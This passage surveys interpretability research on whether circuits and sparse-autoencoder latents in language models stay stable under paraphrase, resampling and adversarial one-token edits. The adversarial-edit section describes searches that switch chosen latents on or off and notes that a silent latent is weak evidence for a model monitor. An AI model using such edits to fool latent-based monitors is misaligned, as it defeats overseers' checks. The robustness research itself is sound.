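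Méloux and colleagues suggest, as a tentative minimum, calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 only if they share about 89% of their edges. This is a hard test for small circuits, since replacing one edge out of seven lowers the overlap to 0.75.

They do not take instability as proof that several circuits are equally valid. More data or better estimates might remove some of the instability, but if several circuits were equally valid, even unlimited data would not single one out.

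### Rewording an instruction and renaming its fields

The study of judge circuits makes a similar comparison on longer prompts. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B rated sentences from 1 to 5 for grammaticality, similarity or entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). The researchers wrote one version of the prompts with a reworded instruction and another that also renamed the fields, for example from "Premise" and "Hypothesis" to "Statement A" and "Statement B". As a reference, they compared the circuits from two random halves of the original prompts. The table gives the overlap between circuits of 100 edges.

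| Model | Task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Fields also renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grammaticality | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Similarity | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entailment | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Grammaticality | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Similarity | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Entailment | 65% | 54% | 43% |

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* concludes that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. Its clearest example is entailment in Qwen, where 200-edge circuits overlapped by 74.9% after rewording and by 65–70% between halves of the data. But in four of the six rows above, rewording changed the circuit more than splitting the data did.

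The overlap between halves is also a lenient baseline for judging the effect of rewording. The halves share no sentences, and each contains only half of the data, whereas the original and reworded prompts contain the same sentences. Chance differences between sentences therefore lower the overlap between halves but not the overlap between wordings, so rewording could have a real effect even if the two overlaps are equal.

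Renaming the fields usually reduced the overlap by a further 10–25 points. The lowest overlap with the original was 18%, for 50-edge similarity circuits in Qwen. By comparison, circuits for different rating tasks overlapped by 24–49%. Components overlapped more than edges did (51–66% in 100-edge circuits), so much of the change was in how the same components were connected.

### Using paraphrases to find a better circuit

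In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) make use of the variation between wordings. They look for the circuit behind the answer to one question, so they have no dataset to average over, and EAP-IG does badly on a single prompt. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama 3.2 1B to do better than a random selection.

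Their remedy, Best-of-N sampling, has four steps:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Score every edge separately on the original and on each paraphrase.
3. Build ten circuits of the same size, one from each set of scores.
4. Run all ten on the original question and keep the one that comes closest to the full model.

To measure closeness, they use

$$1 - \min\left(|1 - f|,\, 1\right),$$

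where $f$ is the circuit's normalised faithfulness on the question. As with CMD, overshooting counts as much as undershooting. If the model scores 0.8 on the question and 0.3 on the corrupted version, circuits that score 0.6 and 1.0 both get 0.6 on this measure.

On MMLU, circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model) averaged about 0.6. EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to reach that level when it used only the original question. Averaging the edge scores over all ten wordings worked no better than using the original alone.

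Some of the improvement must be luck, because the researchers chose the best of ten circuits by the same measure they then reported. Two further results suggest that luck doesn't explain all of it. For one IOI prompt, they compared ten circuits of 500 edges each with a circuit for the whole task, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed gender bias, removing the gender-related SAE latents they found through the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for those found through the worst circuit.

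A circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes worked on the original question when the circuit found on the original failed. The most likely reason is that the model handles both wordings in much the same way, but EAP-IG misjudged some edges on the original. In such cases, differences between the circuits suggest estimation noise.

### Circuits that differ with the order of the names

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports differences between the circuits for different prompts, and noise is a poor explanation for them. Its method, ACC++, traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, so it doesn't require choosing a sample of prompts or a corrupted version of each prompt.

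ACC++ explains why attention heads attend where they do. Before normalisation, the attention from position $d$ to position $s$ is

$$x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s,$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream at the two positions and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights. A singular value decomposition splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, one for each position. Every earlier component can write along every direction, and each such contribution is a candidate *signal*. ACC++ removes the most influential signals one by one until the head's attention to $s$ falls below a threshold. The signals it had to remove become edges of the circuit, and the procedure then moves on to the heads that sent them.

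Franco and colleagues varied IOI prompts by using 15 surface wordings and both orders of the names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct answer, Mary, is the second name in the pair. It comes first if the sentence starts with "When Mary and John". The researchers measured how much the signals overlapped for every pair of prompts, then grouped the most similar circuits.

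GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, one for each order of the names, with no clear division by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups that matched the wordings. The same paraphrase can therefore leave one model's circuit mostly unchanged and alter another's. Random errors near the threshold are unlikely to produce groups that match the name order or the wording this closely.

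GPT-2 seems to use different signals in the two groups of prompts, although head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, is active in both. On the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads send a signal at "Kelly" that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same feature at the final "to", and the match draws the name mover's attention to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, this cue would point to the wrong person, and the name mover instead receives more general signals about parallel or repeated structure. Its combined inputs from the final "to" in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity.

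These labels are only suggestive. In GPT-2, 63% of the signals had a label that matched their strongest examples significantly better than it matched random text, and in Gemma 2 2B only 31% did. ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP to send a signal. A stronger test would be to move the "second item" signal from one prompt to another and check whether the name mover's attention follows it.

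If the explanation is right, a single IOI circuit for both orders combines two methods. This would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that circuits for both orders seemed to need a chain of three edges that circuits for a single order could work without.

Translation is a more drastic rewording. Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits again grouped first by the order of the names, then by language. The languages shared many components, but the signals were often language-specific. Circuits were more alike for languages with more similar syntax ($r = 0.83$), though this correlation rests on only six pairs of languages.

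### Stability and generalisation

A model that has learned a task in general should not need a new method for every version of it. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, makes this idea precise. Instead of choosing which edges to keep, Sun gives each edge $e$ a value,

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right],$$

where $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that edge ablated, $y$ is the right answer and $L$ measures performance. The full list of values is a *soft circuit*. It has no size threshold, so small errors cannot push an edge in or out.

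Sun then divides the task into subtasks, ranks the edges by value in each, and compares the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. Two soft circuits are *α-equivalent* if their correlation is at least $\alpha$. A model is *ε-circuit stable* if the average correlation between the soft circuits of two randomly drawn subtasks exceeds $\varepsilon$ for every division considered. The subtasks could be different wordings of a question, but Sun mainly varied the structure of the problems.

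In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks. At $\alpha = 0.6$, these formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, although the order does not affect the sum. Accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

A model can be right to use a different circuit when the prompt changes, so a changed circuit is a warning sign only if the change in the prompt should make no difference. Brackets never change the value of a logical expression whose only operator is "not". Even so, the small model phi-1.5 used different circuits with and without brackets, and adding them lowered its performance by 40%. Brackets can matter when an expression also contains "and". For example, "not True and False" is false, but "not (True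 and False)" is true. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits for these expressions, but its performance was much more stable.

Sun also found that asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step made their circuits more stable and their answers more accurate on questions about sports. But the subtasks in this experiment were random parts of one dataset, so, as Sun acknowledges, it measures the variance of the soft circuits more than it compares distinct subtasks.

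The evidence linking stability to generalisation is correlational and so far comes from a few models and tasks. To show that stable circuits cause better generalisation, researchers would have to train a model to use more stable circuits and then test it on new kinds of problems. The rank correlation also gives edges with negligible effects as much weight as important ones, and Gemma 2 2B has more than 79,000 edges.

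### A guarantee against changes to the prompt set

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reduce instability by keeping only the edges that a search finds again and again:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability $p$.
2. Run the search on the remaining prompts and record which edges it keeps.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and estimate how often the search keeps each edge.
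4. Certify an edge as part of the circuit if the search keeps it with probability above $\tau$, and as outside the circuit if the search drops it with probability above $\tau$. Abstain in all other cases, which also leaves the edge out.

The guarantee comes from the random deletions. Suppose that someone replaces $r$ of the prompts with any others. With probability $p^r$, the deletions remove all $r$ of them, and the search then sees the same data as before. The replacements can therefore change the probability of keeping an edge by at most $1 - p^r$. A probability that was above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as

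$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, one replacement can lower the probability by at most 0.4, to just over 0.55. Two could lower it by 0.64, so the guarantee covers only one replacement. Adding or removing a prompt also counts as one change. With $p = 0.99$ the guarantee covers 59 changes, but each search then uses only about 1% of the prompts.

Anani and colleagues state that the decision on every certified edge stays the same, with 99.9% confidence. The formula supports a slightly weaker claim, that most searches would still agree with the decision. Suppose a search keeps an edge whenever at least one of six particular prompts remains. With $p = 0.6$, this happens 95.3% of the time, which is enough to certify the edge. Removing one of the six prompts lowers this to 92.2%, and a repeat of the whole procedure would abstain.

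Replacing a prompt with a paraphrase counts as one change, so the guarantee covers paraphrases of up to $r$ prompts. It covers a rewording of the whole dataset only if $r$ is as large as the dataset. A circuit that has the guarantee can still be wrong, because if all the prompts share a template, an edge that matters only for that template can receive every vote.

Most of the experiments used image classifiers, but Anani and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG to search for circuits. The certified circuits matched EAP-IG's perfect accuracy with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on the years task. On a harder version of IOI, with prompts that differed from those used in the search, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. The certified IOI circuit was still large, with about 13% of the model's edges, and the researchers chose the best $p$ and $\tau$ for each task.

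A thousand searches took about 2.4 times as long as one, because the researchers could store the results for each prompt and recombine them. The saving would probably be smaller for ACDC, which decides on edges one after another and would have to repeat those decisions for every sample.

### Telling a changed mechanism from noise

The overlap between circuits found with two wordings is hard to interpret without the overlap between circuits found with two samples of the same wording. For a fair comparison, all the samples should be the same size and contain different examples. If the two overlaps are about equal, noise is enough to explain why the circuits differ. This is the case for Méloux and colleagues' paraphrases, and nearly the case for some of the reworded rating instructions.

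If rewording lowers the overlap further, researchers can test each wording's circuit on the other wording. If both circuits work on both wordings, their edges are probably interchangeable, as they seem to be in Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for common and rare words. But working on both wordings does not prove that a circuit explains the answer, as Yavuz's capital-city neurons showed.

A changed mechanism is the better explanation if each circuit fails on the other's wording and repeated searches find the same split. The strongest evidence would be moving a signal between prompts and seeing the behaviour change as predicted. GPT-2's split by name order is systematic and has a plausible explanation, but it still needs that test. When the fields are renamed, overlap often drops by more than sampling alone can explain, but the drop doesn't show whether the model rates the sentences differently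 or only collects the information at different tokens.

A circuit can also look unchanged when the mechanism has changed. GPT-2 uses the same name mover head for both orders of the names. The mechanisms differ only in the signals that determine where the head attends, so a comparison of heads would miss the change.

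## Whether findings survive adversarial changes to the input

A score averaged over paraphrases, such as paraphrase consistency, can be high even if a finding fails badly on a few wordings. Suppose a latent stays active on 95% of the paraphrases of a sentence. If its failures are independent, someone who tries 20 paraphrases has a 64% chance of finding at least one that leaves it inactive. A search that uses earlier results to choose each new paraphrase may need far fewer attempts.

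Worst-case tests look for the input that does the most damage. For a latent, the question is whether some small change to the input can switch it on or off while the meaning, or the model's output, stays the same. For a circuit, it is how far the circuit's output can be from the model's on any prompt that belongs to the task. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output distribution on prompt $x$, and $C(x, \tilde x)$ the circuit's when the corrupted prompt $\tilde x$ supplies all signals from outside it. The largest gap is then

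$$\max_{x,\, \tilde x} D_{\text{KL}}\left(M(x) \,\Vert\, C(x, \tilde x)\right),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence.

### Ordinary prompts on which a circuit fails

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) was an early test of this kind. It covered two published circuits in GPT-2 small, for IOI and for completing a range of years, and one in a four-layer model, for completing Python documentation. The researchers filled in the usual templates at random, rather than searching for difficult prompts, and compared a million pairs of original and corrupted prompts for each task.

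Original and corrupted prompts were paired in two ways. In matched pairs, the corrupted prompt differed from the original only in the ways it had when the circuits were first tested. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, both prompts had the same place and object. In mixed pairs, any original could be paired with any corrupted prompt.

| Task | Pairs | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
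|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Documentation | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Documentation | mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Years | mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The years circuit was the most robust. With matched pairs, its highest-ranked answers were valid later years even in the ten worst cases. The IOI circuit's output was usually close to the model's on matched pairs, but its largest divergence was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one of the worst prompts, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the text ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". GPT-2 correctly continues with "Stephen", but the circuit makes "Jacob" at least 800 times as probable as "Stephen".

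This prompt is ordinary. Prompts about a kiss or a necklace had especially large divergences, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But they had only eight objects to compare, and the worst mixed pair involved a basketball, which has no obvious romantic association.

The choice of corrupted prompt may explain some of the failures. In three of the ten matched IOI pairs where the circuit did worst, the first name in the corrupted prompt was the wrong answer to the original, so the signals from outside the circuit carried the wrong name in the position where the right one belonged. On the documentation task, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit answered "file" all seven times, although the original prompts had no such parameter. These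 cases still count against the circuits, because they show that connections outside them can determine the answer.

Mixed pairs are a harsher test, and the IOI circuit's average divergence of 5.15 means that it fails on typical pairs too. The researchers defend the test by arguing that the published explanation of IOI does not depend on the place or the object. But Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of corrupted prompt also changes what a circuit has to do by itself, so the matched pairs are a fairer test of the original claim. The matched results are compatible with Geng and colleagues' later finding that the IOI circuit gives the model's answer on 99% of prompts, because the severe failures could all be in the remaining 1%.

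Random sampling can bound how common such failures are. If researchers draw 1,049 independent pairs, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Such a sample cannot bound the maximum, and the templates cover only a tiny part of the sentences that describe one person giving something to another.

### Guarantees for every input in a region

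The 2024 paper proposed making worst-case divergence part of the search for circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do something close to this for small image classifiers. They require the circuit's output $f_C$ to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's output $f_G$ on every input near a given image $x$:

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

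Testing altered inputs one by one cannot establish that a circuit's output stays close to the model's on all of them, because there are infinitely many. Hadad and colleagues instead join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and use verification software to prove a bound on the difference between their outputs. Their search starts with the whole model and removes a component only if the software can prove that the bound still holds.

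They compared these verified circuits with circuits found by the same search when it checked only sampled inputs. On four image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the sampling-based circuits met the requirement throughout the region. All the verified circuits met it, by construction, and they were only one to three components larger on average. The verified search took between 3 and 50 minutes, while the sampling-based search took less than half a second.

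The same approach can cover the choice of ablation signal, meaning the values that replace the outputs of components excluded from the circuit. The circuit's output must stay close to the model's for any replacement values that some input in the region could produce. Of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found using zeros or averages as replacements, only 33–63% met this requirement.

Requiring both guarantees together also helps with minimality. Under an ordinary faithfulness test, adding a component to a circuit that passes can make it fail, so a search that removes one component at a time may stop at a circuit that would still pass if two were removed together. A circuit that tolerates every possible signal from a component also tolerates the component's real signal, so adding the component cannot break the circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the regions,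 the one-at-a-time search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it.

Verification software cannot yet handle large language models. Text also poses a problem that images do not, because most vectors in a small region around a prompt's token vectors correspond to no word, while a natural paraphrase may lie far outside that region. Even a proof that a finding holds throughout the region could therefore give little evidence about whether the finding survives rewording.

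Researchers who cannot prove such bounds often test circuits on unfamiliar data instead, but a circuit can be accurate there without being faithful to the model. Anani and colleagues tested circuits from the image classifier ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The full model was right on 7% of the images, ordinary circuits on 60% and certified circuits on 94%. Each circuit saw only images of the class it was meant to recognise, so a bias towards that class improves its score. At 94%, the certified circuits must disagree with the model on at least 87% of the images, so they may be better classifiers than the model but cannot explain its mistakes. Their IOI result has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the certified circuit scored 91% on the harder prompts and GPT-2 scored 79%, which means the two disagree on at least 12% of them.

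### Latents that fall silent on similar text

Latents often fail to activate on relevant text even without adversarial changes to the input. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 passages that activate a latent, had a language model write ten new passages with the same property, and measured the fraction that activated the latent, which they call its *sensitivity*. The method needs no written label, so a bad label cannot cause a low score.

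They applied it to a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million latents. Most latents scored well, including most of the 1,347 with excellent label scores. But 82 of those 1,347 failed to activate on at least half of the new passages, and 23 failed to activate on at least 80%. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

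Absorption explains some of these misses. The true share of unreliable latents may be higher, because Tian and colleagues left out latents that were too rare or that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs. Among the latents they tested, average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied a different cause that applies to TopK SAEs. A latent can drop out of the top $k$ because others overtake it, even if its own score barely changes. In one example with $k = 128$, a latent ranked 128th, with a score only 0.022 above the cutoff, and a paraphrase with the same content moved it to 155th.

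A latent's distance from the cutoff predicted whether it would disappear. Paraphrasing deactivated 94% of the active latents closest to the cutoff, but only 0.6% of those farthest from it. Latents active on only 0.5–5% of inputs were affected most. In GPT-2 SAEs, their average sensitivity fell from 0.65 with 32 active latents to 0.50 with 128, while reconstruction improved. Dictionary width made almost no difference in these SAEs, but the widest had only 12,288 latents. On Gemma 2 9B, widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents at a fixed $k$ lowered sensitivity slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65, consistent with Tian and colleagues' result.

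These numbers are hard to apply to normal use because Huang and colleagues gave the SAE the average activation over all the tokens in a text, although they had trained it on single tokens. Latents that researchers read token by token may be more or less sensitive.

### Changing a single token

The studies so far used paraphrases that were not chosen adversarially. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to replace or add one token in a short text. They tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on texts such as news headlines and film reviews. They measured what share of the most active latents stayed the same, and whether one chosen latent switched on or off.

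A one-token change to the input was often enough to alter which latents were active. When the goal was to change the latents as much as possible, only about 20–30% of the most active ones remained. When the goal was to match the latents of an unrelated text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. The search could also switch more than 60% of the latents chosen as targets, and about 90% when the goal was to turn them off. It consistently failed only at turning on the latents that were least active to begin with, many of which may never activate on any input.

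Li and colleagues also replaced single words with synonyms, without searching for adversarial replacements. On average, 66–73% of the most active latents stayed among the most active, and none of the chosen latents switched on or off. Latents that look stable in a synonym test can therefore still fail under adversarial changes.

For anyone who monitors a model through its latents, a silent latent is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent.

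Some of this change may not be an error. The search limited the number of tokens it changed but did not require the meaning to stay the same. In a headline of five to ten tokens, one new word can change the subject, and a good set of features should then change too. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly. That is reasonable for most edits, but less so for edits that a search selected for their effect.

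### Whether the fault lies in the SAE or the model

To test whether the model's own representation had changed, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations. Each probe detected one broad property, such as whether a headline was about business, and was right on at least 90% of the original texts. After the one-token changes, the rate at which the probes missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points across twelve combinations of model and dataset, and did not rise at all in four of them. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's representation stayed largely intact and that the SAE is the fragile part.

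The comparison favours the probes, however, because the search targeted the SAE. A fair test would also run a search against the probe, with the same one-token budget. The probes' task was also easier, because each tracked one broad property, which a text can keep while many of its details change, whereas the overlap score covers all of the most active latents.

An SAE computes its latents only from the model's activations, so the adversarial edits must have changed the activations somewhat, but how much is unknown. If the edits moved the activations no further than synonyms do, the SAE would be magnifying small differences, as Huang and colleagues' results on the TopK cutoff suggest it can. If the edits moved the activations much further, the change in latents would be partly due to the model.

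### Probes and steering directions on reworded data

A linear probe is the natural baseline for any latent meant as a detector. It held up well under Li and colleagues' edits, and no SAE latent matched it in Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments. But these tests are narrow, and a probe can learn the wording or topic that its labelled examples share, so good results on new texts from the same dataset do not show that it would work on another.

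There is less evidence about steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected latents for steering five personality traits, using 500 pairs of texts per trait, and then repeated the selection test after another language model reworded all the texts. All five latents passed again, but the test was lenient. A latent had to be active on at least 20% of the texts with or without the trait, and the two counts had to differ by more than 80.

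On the reworded texts, some latents detect their trait much better than others. The conscientiousness latent was active on 349 texts with the trait and 20 without it, so it would classify about 83% of the texts correctly. The openness latent was active on 208 texts with the trait and 113 without it, which gives about 60%, not far above guessing.

Passing this test also does not show that steering still works on reworded prompts. A latent can detect a trait in reworded text even if adding its direction no longer has the intended effect. Testing steering would require applying it on both the original and reworded prompts and comparing the model's answers, ideally also with those it gives when simply instructed to adopt the trait.

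### Training for stability

If latents drop out because others overtake them, training can try to keep them ahead. Huang and colleagues added a term to the SAE's loss that uses pairs of texts with the same meaning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_i \left[\gamma - \left(a_i(x') - B(x')\right)\right]_+ .$$

Here $i$ runs over the latents active on the original text, $a_i(x')$ is latent $i$'s score on the paraphrase, and $B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. The bracket is zero once $a_i(x')$ exceeds $B(x')$ by $\gamma$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term.

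On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 SAEs from 0.467 to 0.555 and increased the reconstruction error by only about 1%. The gain was larger on the texts used to choose the settings, from 0.585 to 0.707. A simpler term that rewards the same latents for being active on both texts achieved more than half of that larger gain. Forcing a wide gap at the cutoff for every input lowered sensitivity and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

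The method did not work as well on other models. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already above 0.9, and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B, a drop small enough to be noise.

Even on GPT-2, part of the gain may not reflect meaning. A latent that is active on everything would have perfect sensitivity, so Huang and colleagues also checked how often latents stayed active on an unrelated text. The share that stayed active on the true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the gap between that share and the share for the unrelated text grew only from 0.238 to 0.248. Most of the improvement therefore came from latents becoming more likely to stay active on any text. Huang and colleagues also did not test the new SAEs against adversarial edits.

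Another approach is to make the model itself more robust. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial inputs exploit interference between features that share dimensions. If so, training a model to resist such inputs should reduce superposition and make its activations easier for an SAE to reconstruct.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports a small difference in this direction. With the same dictionary size and sparsity, reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for an adversarially trained model than for a standard one, and the result held across three SAE seeds. Lower error does not show that the latents are harder to manipulate. Checking that would require running a test like Li and colleagues' on both models.

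*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that inserting an SAE into a language model makes adversarial inputs designed for the original model less effective, and that sparser SAEs weaken these inputs more. This result concerns the model's output, so it does not contradict the finding that the latents are fragile. It also does not show that the modified model is robust to inputs designed specifically for it.
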